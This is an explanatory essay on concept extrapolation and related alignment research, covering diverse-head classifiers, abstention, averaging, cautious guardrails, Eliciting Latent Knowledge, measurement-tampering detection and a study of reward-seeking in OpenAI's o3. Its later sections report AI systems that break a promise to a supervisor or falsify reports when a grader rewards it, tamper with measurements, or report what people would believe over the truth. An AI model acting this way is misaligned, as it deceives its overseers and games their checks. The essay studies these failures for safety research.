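The heads may agree because the wrong hypotheses have been ruled out or because the heads missed them. Developers can distinguish these cases by testing a finished head on new target images chosen at random. If the head labels all 59 images in such a sample correctly, developers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on the target data is below 5 per cent, however many hypotheses there were. The test is a weak check on rare kinds of image, and it requires people who can label the images correctly.

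In the AXRP interview, Armstrong called asking a human a "practical stopgap for current systems" and said it would ultimately not work. His alternatives include extrapolating what idealised human feedback would be and acting conservatively across the candidates.

### Pursuing several goals at once

Armstrong's conservative approach uses diminishing returns. He argues that no one knows exactly how to trade liberty against the absence of pain, but that many different trade-offs lead to very good worlds. He suggests, for example, adding up the logarithms of the candidate values.

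To see the effect, suppose an AI system divides its resources among K goals. Goal i has probability pᵢ of being the intended one and receives a share xᵢ. A plain average of the goals can favour putting everything into whichever is slightly easier to achieve. The cautious system instead maximises

p₁ log x₁ + … + p_K log x_K.

The best choice is xᵢ = pᵢ, which gives each goal a share equal to its probability. Every goal on the list gets some share, because the logarithm falls without limit as a share approaches zero.

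Cautious decisions protect the intended goal only if it is on the list, and a long list reduces its weight. If a thousand equally likely goals compete for the same resources, the intended one gets 0.1 per cent of them. The result is better when one action serves several goals, as in CoinRun, where the agent could pick up the coin and still go right.

Filan objected that some extrapolations have nothing in common. Someone who wants a high bank balance might always want it high, or might want it low once the blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point, no outcome is good under both hypotheses. If u is the balance on a scale from 0 to 1, its value is u under the first hypothesis and 1 − u under the second. The sum log(u) + log(1 − u), the same formula that made D-BAT's third model hedge, is highest at u = 1/2, so the cautious system aims for a mediocre balance.

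Armstrong agreed that the approach works badly for directly opposed values and called it a placeholder, not a full method. But he said that a real preference for the reversal should leave some trace in the person's behaviour, and that the system should ignore the reversal if there is no such trace. He also expected strange extrapolations to cancel out, because for each one that reverses a value, another strengthens it.

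Filan replied that the average of a value and its opposite is zero, which would leave the system indifferent. Armstrong answered that suddenly not caring about human life and suddenly caring twice as much are equally valid departures from the normal extrapolation. If the normal value is X, these two are worth 0 and 2X, which average to X. But the opposite value, −X, would have to be paired with 3X to give the same average. The strange extrapolations cancel only if they are balanced around the normal one, so the method must already treat the normal one as central. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction and fell back on his earlier reasons for excluding such reversals, which apply before any cautious combination begins.

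### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

A simpler cautious option for a classifier is to give no answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses a strategy that labels an example only when all consistent hypotheses agree on its label. If the intended hypothesis is in the model class and the training labels are correct, the strategy never mislabels an example.

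No other strategy with this guarantee can answer more often. If two consistent hypotheses disagree on an example, either might be the intended one, so any answer could be wrong. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) explains that the largest share of examples such a strategy can answer is one minus the probability that consistent hypotheses disagree on an example. *Disagreement-based active learning* uses the same disagreement to decide when to ask for a label.

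That region can be large. For a finite class and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the share of unanswered examples is at most roughly the number of hypotheses divided by m, and that this guarantee is nearly the best possible. The number of examples needed for ordinary learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so certainty can require far more training examples. For infinite classes there may be no guarantee at all, since even with linear classifiers some distributions force the strategy to leave every example unanswered.

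The worst cases resemble the earlier one in which each label ruled out a single hypothesis. The *star number* measures this structure. It is the largest number of examples for which some hypothesis has, for each example, a rival that disagrees with it on that example and none of the others. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) explains that the star number determines how often the strategy must abstain when nothing is known about the distribution. For cut-offs on a line, such as the smile cut-offs, the star number is two.

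El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantees assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, but in the faces task they don't. The four rules based on expression and caption agree on the two familiar kinds of face and disagree on the two conflicting kinds, so if all four kinds are equally common, the strategy answers half the time. If the class also includes rules that use a pixel that is always red in training and always yellow in the target data, the strategy never answers.

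A system can abstain when consistent hypotheses disagree without having a list of them. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener add the new example to the training data, first with one label and then with the other. If a linear boundary can separate the data both times, consistent hypotheses disagree about the example and the system abstains. Developers could try the same test with a neural network, but a sufficiently flexible network would fit either label for almost any image, so the system would almost always abstain.

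#### Agreement among a few heads

Checking only the trained heads lets a system answer more often, but it removes the guarantee. Suppose the intended rule requires a smile, the caption HAPPY and a bright background. If a smiling face with that caption appears against a dark background, an expression head and a caption head both classify it as happy, and both are wrong.

Adding heads reduces the risk only if they sample the set of consistent hypotheses well. If 100 hypotheses drawn at random from that set agree on an image, developers can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3 per cent of the set disagrees, but the intended hypothesis may be in that 3 per cent.

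Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, restores a guarantee by restricting the class of hypotheses instead of sampling from it. The method fixes the features and considers every head whose scores change slowly between nearby images. A head's *margin* on an image is the score of its chosen label minus the highest other score. Suppose every allowed head must have a margin of at least 2 on a labelled cat, and margins can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. Every allowed head then labels any image less than half a unit away as a cat. The system labels an image when these limits leave only one possible label.

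When people labelled 50 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, their labels settled 80.4 per cent of the set if the images were chosen to have as many close neighbours as possible, 51.5 per cent if they were chosen at random, and 13.9 per cent under farthest-first selection. Khosravani stresses that the method certifies only that the allowed heads agree, not that they are correct. The network that produced the features had also trained on labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, so its features already suited the intended categories. Under a complete spurious correlation, a face's nearest labelled neighbours might share its caption instead of its expression, and all the allowed heads could then agree on the wrong answer.

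*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the assumption that the class contains a perfect hypothesis. Under certain conditions, a system that can abstain does as well as the best hypothesis in the class on the examples it answers, and it abstains less as training data increase. The exact method requires too much computation in general, so the paper uses an approximation.

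### Averaging away the shortcuts

Averaging the heads' predictions gives an answer for every image, and it can work even when each model relies partly on a shortcut. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dog with brown fur standing on grass. In the training data, brown fur is associated with camels and grass with cows. One model uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur.

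| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but their average is right, because they share the useful feature and make different mistakes.

Lin and colleagues also analyse two models that each use two reliable features and three spurious ones, with no features in common. In new data, each spurious feature takes a random value with probability p. Each model's error is p³/9, while the error of their average is

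2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729.

At p = 0.9, averaging reduces the error from 8.1 to 2.7 per cent.

They tested this on handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which matched the digit in training. At p = 0.7, two networks scored 71.1 and 71.8 per cent, and averaging them raised the score to 78.6 per cent. At p = 0.9, the networks scored 26.0 and 26.6 per cent, and averaging them raised the score to only 29.3 per cent. With a single coloured patch, averaging helped little because both networks learned the same shortcut.

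Averaging therefore works best when most models share a reliable feature and the many unreliable features fail separately. The faces task meets neither condition, and because an expression head and a caption head give opposite answers on every conflicting image, their average is a tie. The correction in the dog example is also impossible with only two labels, since two models that are both wrong must favour the same wrong label.

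Lee and colleagues found in their work on HyRe that an equal average of the heads often did worse than one well-chosen head, especially on data far from the training distribution. They explain that averaging blurs the differences between heads that represent different but valid interpretations of the training data.

### Preparing for the worst plausible hypothesis

When a mistake could be dangerous, averaging predictions may hide a minority's warning. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member predicts, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's.

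Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues use a Bayesian version that ranks theories by their probability given the data. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the correct theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the correct theory stays in the set at all times. This holds even if the data do not come from a fixed distribution, but the correct theory must have nonzero prior probability. A *guardrail* can then block any action that is too dangerous according to at least one theory in the set.

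The bound does little to shorten the list in concept extrapolation. Suppose all 64 rules for three agreeing features start out equally likely. They stay equally likely because they all fit the source data. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. Every rule passes, because even the last one has 1/64 of the total. For each missing pattern, half the rules give one label and half give the other, so if one label means "harmful", the guardrail blocks every unfamiliar case. A prior that favours simple rules could reduce the set, but if the intended rule has a low prior, α must be lower still.

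This caution is useful in one important case. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that harm has occurred with the theory that a sensor has recorded harm. The two theories agree until someone or something tampers with the sensor, so no earlier data can separate them. If α is small enough, both remain in the set. The system would then try to avoid even the first instance of tampering, provided that tampering counts as harmful under the first theory.

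They tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward rules. Rewards above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so the actions with the highest rewards were the most dangerous. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died, while an α close to 0 blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With equal priors on the 1,024 rules, a 95 per cent guarantee needs α below 1/20,480, which makes the guardrail very cautious.

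Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution among the open problems, along with finding the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly enough to check each action. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would again involve people. Information from people can make a cautious system more useful by ruling out the hypotheses that force it to abstain. In the faces task, labels for one face of each conflicting kind would leave only one of the four rules, and the system could then answer in every case.

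## Does the method fail for concepts that humans lack?

A person can label a frowning face marked HAPPY because people understand both expressions and captions. But developers would also like to use concept extrapolation for systems that know more than they do, and such a system may have to extend a goal to situations that nobody can judge. The argument that the method then fails has four premises:

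1. A more capable system may use features that no person has named.
2. The target data that developers have now may not show those features coming apart from familiar ones.
3. People may be unable to label the cases on which the remaining hypotheses disagree.
4. The intended hypothesis may be harder to learn than one that predicts what people would say.

If the target data don't separate two hypotheses, training doesn't push the heads to learn the difference. Even if the heads do learn it, nobody can choose between them without reliable labels. Training may also never produce the intended head if a rule that predicts people's answers is easier to learn. These problems can arise even when only two hypotheses fit the source data.

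### Features that nobody has named

Suppose a robotic surgeon learns from labelled cases which operations leave a dog healthy, then finds a plan that would rebuild the dog as its mirror image. Every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because its molecules would have the opposite handedness to those in its food. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would not think to ask about it. Every dog in the training data has the normal handedness, so rules that use this feature and rules that ignore it both fit the data, as with the earlier pixel that was always red.

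Turning a dog around or mirroring a diamond is harmless, but a system can't work that out from the geometry alone. Which changes matter depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds.

Existing models use cues that people miss. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that pretrained language models are far better than people at guessing a blogger's gender from a piece of writing. Prompting with people's less accurate labels did not bring out the models' full ability. Networks can also learn the CIFAR-10 patterns mentioned earlier, which match no human category. These results support the first premise well, but nobody has shown that extending a concept such as health will often depend on such features.

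DivDis and ACE don't need a concept to have a name, because they compare the labels that heads give to target examples and never use a list of features. A head could therefore learn about handedness if the target data included some mirrored dogs. A dispute in 2022 was partly about whether developers will have such data in time.

### Does work on image classifiers carry over?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts what he calls a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's capabilities will generalise far beyond its training but its alignment with people's goals will not. He published an exchange about this with Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of Aligned AI, which also included criticisms by Rob Bensinger.

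Bensinger doubted that making an image classifier more cautious has much in common with making a highly capable system safe. He compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. He worried that work on classifiers would divert effort and create a false sense of progress. He thought understanding what happens inside AI systems was the more urgent bottleneck.

Armstrong replied that AI systems tend to learn simple proxies for a goal, which work in typical environments. When the system becomes smarter or the environment changes, its model of the world becomes more complicated and the proxy stops matching the goal. He wants the system's reward function to update at the same time as its world model. In his account, the faces task is a small version of this problem. The labelled photographs stand for the typical environment, and the unlabelled ones, in which expression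 and caption conflict, stand for the more complicated world model. Generating several candidate reward functions is the first step in updating the reward function.

He chose such a narrow task because he had concluded, after many years, that philosophy and mathematics could take the work no further for the moment and that practical experiments were necessary. He also saw an unexpected benefit, because when the algorithm picks out an ambiguous image, people can see how its hypotheses differ, even if nobody can describe the features it uses.

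Soares thought the general aim sounded potentially promising, but he did not see how the experiments served it. He understood the concrete proposal as having classifiers ask for labels on ambiguous data, which he considered worth doing but shallow. Armstrong answered that asking for labels was a minor part of the method and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down. Besides the alternatives he gave in the AXRP interview, he suggested rejecting candidates that have the formal structure of wireheading.

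Armstrong is right that the method can use other kinds of selection, but this doesn't answer the objection about world models. In the faces task and CoinRun, developers give the system new data that separate two features they already recognise, and the system does not develop new concepts. If a system formed a new concept between training runs, its heads would stay the same until someone noticed and collected suitable data. Soares expects many gains in capability to come from outside the training process, much as human knowledge accumulated in culture and textbooks rather than in genes. None of the experiments on concept extrapolation tests that situation.

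The second premise is therefore plausible, since the earlier calculations showed that target data can miss a rare conflict between features. But there is no evidence about how often this would happen with new concepts in highly capable systems.

### Saying what is true or what people would believe

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, described a problem called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which people have the right concept but cannot check whether it applies. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes early camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the cameras will show later. To do this well, it may need to represent what happens to the diamond even when the cameras don't show it. A second part, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal state and answers the question "Is the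 diamond in the vault?"

People train the reporter on cases they can judge, but two different kinds of reporter fit those cases. A *direct translator* outputs what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond, while a *human simulator* outputs what a person watching the footage would conclude.

| Situation | Diamond in the vault? | Diamond visible on camera? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
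|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary theft | no | no | no | no |
| Theft, with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera | no | yes | no | yes |
| Diamond safe, but hidden from the camera | yes | no | yes | no |

The first two rows are like the source data in the faces task, and the last two are like the conflicting images. But a person who labels the third case from the footage will answer "yes", which matches the simulator. In the faces task, one label on a conflicting image was enough to reject the wrong head, but here that label would lead us to reject the right one.

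Training could favour the simulator even if people labelled only cases they were sure about. A powerful predictor might represent the vault in a way that has little to do with human ideas of objects and places, so the translator would need a long, complicated set of rules to turn that representation into an answer about the diamond. The simulator needs a model of how people interpret video, and that model doesn't become more complicated as the predictor's concepts become stranger. But if the predictor has a simple internal signal for the diamond's location, reading it could be much easier than simulating a person.

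The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it counts a plausible story of failure against a proposal whether or not the failure is likely. The vault example therefore shows only that the simulator could be easier to learn.

Mistakes in the labels would help the simulator. In the description-length formula of Marty and colleagues, each label that a rule fails to predict adds to the rule's total length. Suppose the footage misleads people in one case in a thousand. The simulator predicts these mistakes, but the translator has to treat them as noise, which adds about 0.0114 bits per label to its total. With a million labels, the simulator would have the lower total even if its description were 11,000 bits longer than the translator's. More labels of the same quality would increase its advantage.

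Soares adds that a reporter may stop working when the main system invents abstractions that the reporter can't interpret. A reporter that can interpret them must itself be very capable, and developers then have to make sure it keeps reporting accurately.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Among experiments on concept extrapolation, the measurement-tampering tests by Daniels and colleagues come closest to the vault problem. They use one head for the real outcome and one for the measurements. The measurements are always accurate in the source data, but an agent sometimes tampers with them in the target data.

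They used small language models for both the diamond task and a second task about events in generated stories. A method's score was the chance that it ranked a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method was a *probe*, a classifier that reads a model's internal state, trained to recognise cases in which the measurements disagree. It scored 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on the stories.

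ACE nearly matched the probe on diamonds. On the stories, it scored below the probe but well above two simple baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines on both tasks but scored below ACE, especially on the stories. Unlike the probe, neither method learned from disagreements between individual measurements. Daniels and colleagues suggest that not relying on these disagreements could be useful against an agent skilled enough never to leave traces of failed tampering.

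These are good results for a case in which the measurements can mislead people, but they rely on knowing how the two hypotheses differ. In these tasks, the agent never tampers when the outcome is really good, so the researchers trained the heads to disagree in only one direction, with the outcome head predicting "bad" and the measurement head predicting "good". This also let them tell which head was which without target labels. They also assumed that the heads disagree on at least 10 per cent of the target data, and about 10 per cent of the untrusted cases were in fact fake successes.

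In the vault table, this assumption rules out the last row, where the diamond is safe but hidden. If such cases were common, the training loss would not encourage the heads to separate on them. A developer who knew only that two unfamiliar hypotheses disagreed would not know which direction to choose. The experiment shows that knowledge about the form of a disagreement can replace labels, but people had to supply that knowledge, and the concept was ordinary.

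### Could a method extend a concept safely by itself?

A stronger solution would not need people to judge the difficult cases. *Automated ontology identification* is the task of finding something inside a predictor that matches a human concept and can answer questions people can't check. One argument is meant to show that no method can do this safely from a narrow set of examples.

It begins with an *easy set*, a group of cases that people can recognise as easy and answer perfectly. It then assumes that a method can always find a reporter that never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Developers could use the method repeatedly:

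1. Train a reporter on the easy set.
2. Add the new cases in which it says "yes". Their labels must be correct, because the reporter never says "yes" wrongly.
3. Train another reporter on the larger set, and continue.

If the method always succeeds while any case whose true answer is "yes" remains unfound, the process can end only when it has found them all. A few ordinary examples would then settle, for every possible situation, however strange, whether the diamond is in the vault.

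That seems implausible because people extend concepts according to their purposes. Suppose the organisers of a paragliding event distinguish licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and a very experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence. Whether they should treat this pilot as licensed depends on whether they care more about legal rules or skill. If every licensed pilot in the examples is experienced and every unlicensed one is a beginner, the examples don't show which matters more to the organisers. The argument's conclusion is that a method with these guarantees probably can't exist, although the argument doesn't establish a formal contradiction.

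One good objection is that the process can add new cases every round and still never cover many others. Suppose a classifier can judge only short essays, and each round lets it remove one more space from the end of an essay before judging it. However many rounds it runs, it will never cover a long essay with no spaces at the end. Another objection is that small errors accumulate. If each added label independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that 10,000 added labels are all correct is less than one in 20,000.

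A deeper problem is that repeated training can't create information. Anything learned in later rounds must already follow from the original examples and the method's assumptions. So if we suppose that the method will succeed at every step, we have already assumed most of the surprising conclusion. A method could still extend a concept some distance and then get no further.

The reply is that knowing when to stop also requires knowledge of human purposes, as the mirrored dog and diamond illustrate. But a reporter could call doubtful cases ambiguous, and a planning system could choose only plans whose outcomes are clear. The Alignment Research Center's version of the problem likewise covers only questions with unambiguous answers. Setting ambiguous cases aside helps if the system can recognise them, but an owner who didn't know about handedness would see nothing ambiguous about the mirrored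 dog.

A simpler argument doesn't involve repetition. If two possible concepts fit the same examples but give opposite answers in a new case, a reporter that must never say "yes" wrongly has to say "no". This resembles the earlier strategy of answering only when every consistent hypothesis agrees. With a flexible network, that strategy would almost never answer. The same reasoning would rule out a guarantee for telling cats from dogs, but networks do that well because their inductive bias suits the task. So the argument works against guarantees that make no assumptions, but not against methods that usually work.

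*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies a family of imperfect stand-ins for the intended goal and how many of them a learner must see to do well on the rest. Each stand-in has its own examples, measure of error and acceptable level of error. The guarantees depend on assumptions about how well the family represents the goal and how the observed stand-ins relate to the unobserved ones.

Concept extrapolation avoids part of the difficulty because it does not rely on the examples alone to identify one safe extension. When people choose among the heads, their choice can add information about their purposes, if they can judge the cases on which the heads disagree.

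### Do labels on easy cases carry over to hard ones?

If people can't judge those cases, developers might train a model on easier ones and rely on *easy-to-hard generalization*. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues in which models trained on easy questions often did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

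Kordi and colleagues tested this with a finer measure of difficulty. They collected the answers of thousands of language models to questions from six benchmarks, and estimated each question's difficulty b and each model's ability a by assuming that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

They then sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The benefit of training shrank as the test level got further from the training level, and sometimes the trained model did worse than it had before training.

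This makes it risky to assume that easy labels are enough, but a model can fail a hard question because it lacks the ability, rather than because it learned the wrong concept. The difficulty levels also reflect what is hard for models, which had little relation to most measures of what is hard for people. The results are therefore only weak evidence about cases that a model can solve but people can't judge.

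*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of rival hypotheses. It tests methods for getting language models to identify true statements without labels from the task itself. Some methods used labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and others used no labels. In one test, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt described a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. When one solution was given extra punctuation instead, accuracy usually changed by less than five points.

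Another test used true and false political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, most methods still sorted the statements by political leaning. They found the most prominent feature in the model, much as an ordinary classifier relies on the caption in the faces task.

Canavan and colleagues also combined up to 256 probes, hoping that at least one would track truth, which is similar to the hope behind training many heads. Some combinations resisted the influence of political leaning, but none worked reliably across the tests. A combination that failed may still have contained a good probe, because the researchers used weighted sums of the probes instead of selecting one with target labels.

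A third test bears on whether a system can tell when to stop. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. Ideally, a method would give confident scores to the maths and uncertain ones to the value judgements, but every method without full supervision was about equally confident on both.

A concept that is clear to people can also be hard to elicit from a model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A method that used the model to search for consistent labels did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connected the sun with the quality of a poem. Heads trained without information about the intended concept could miss it for the same reason.

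Even successful transfer is hard to confirm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that developers can trust an easy training task only as far as they can evaluate performance on the hard one. As an alternative, it discusses breaking a hard question into easier parts that people can judge. In the dog example, asking whether the animal could digest ordinary food would reveal the problem even to people who lack the concept of handedness. So people can sometimes judge a case they can't label directly, but someone still has to find the right smaller questions.

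The third premise has the best support of the four. People clearly can't judge some cases from the information they have, and labels on easier cases don't reliably replace the missing judgments.

### A goal that fits every label

A rule that predicts the grader's label fits any label the grader gives, as the human simulator does in the vault. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules in language models trained by reinforcement learning, where a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. "Do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards" produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

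To separate the two goals, the researchers made two copies of each model and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set of documents said that the grader wanted one thing and the developers wanted the opposite, and the other set said the reverse. The researchers then compared how the copies behaved. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

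| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference rose from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The grader's influence on harmless choices of programming style also grew during training. Results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less.

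The evidence comes from one training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Still, it makes the fourth premise more credible, because it shows that training can move a real model towards the rule that predicts its grader. It does not show that this rule is simpler than the intended one. The tests also do not involve concepts that people lack, since people understand promises and quotation marks.

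Højmark and colleagues warn that the usual remedy, adding training examples on which the two goals conflict, may fail because a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments will also score well on the new examples. In terms of concept extrapolation, more labels from the same grader can never rule out the hypothesis that the correct label is whatever the grader gives. If the grader makes mistakes, those labels can rule out the intended hypothesis.

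Their own method avoids this difficulty because the documents specify what each party wants, so the researchers know which behaviour belongs to which goal without needing labels. But they had to name the rival goals first, and they acknowledge that an untested party might influence the models more than the grader does. They are also unsure whether the method will keep working. Larger models may represent graders, users and developers more clearly, but much more reinforcement learning could produce concepts that ordinary documents can't express. Nobody could write the pair of documents needed to test for a goal based on such a concept.
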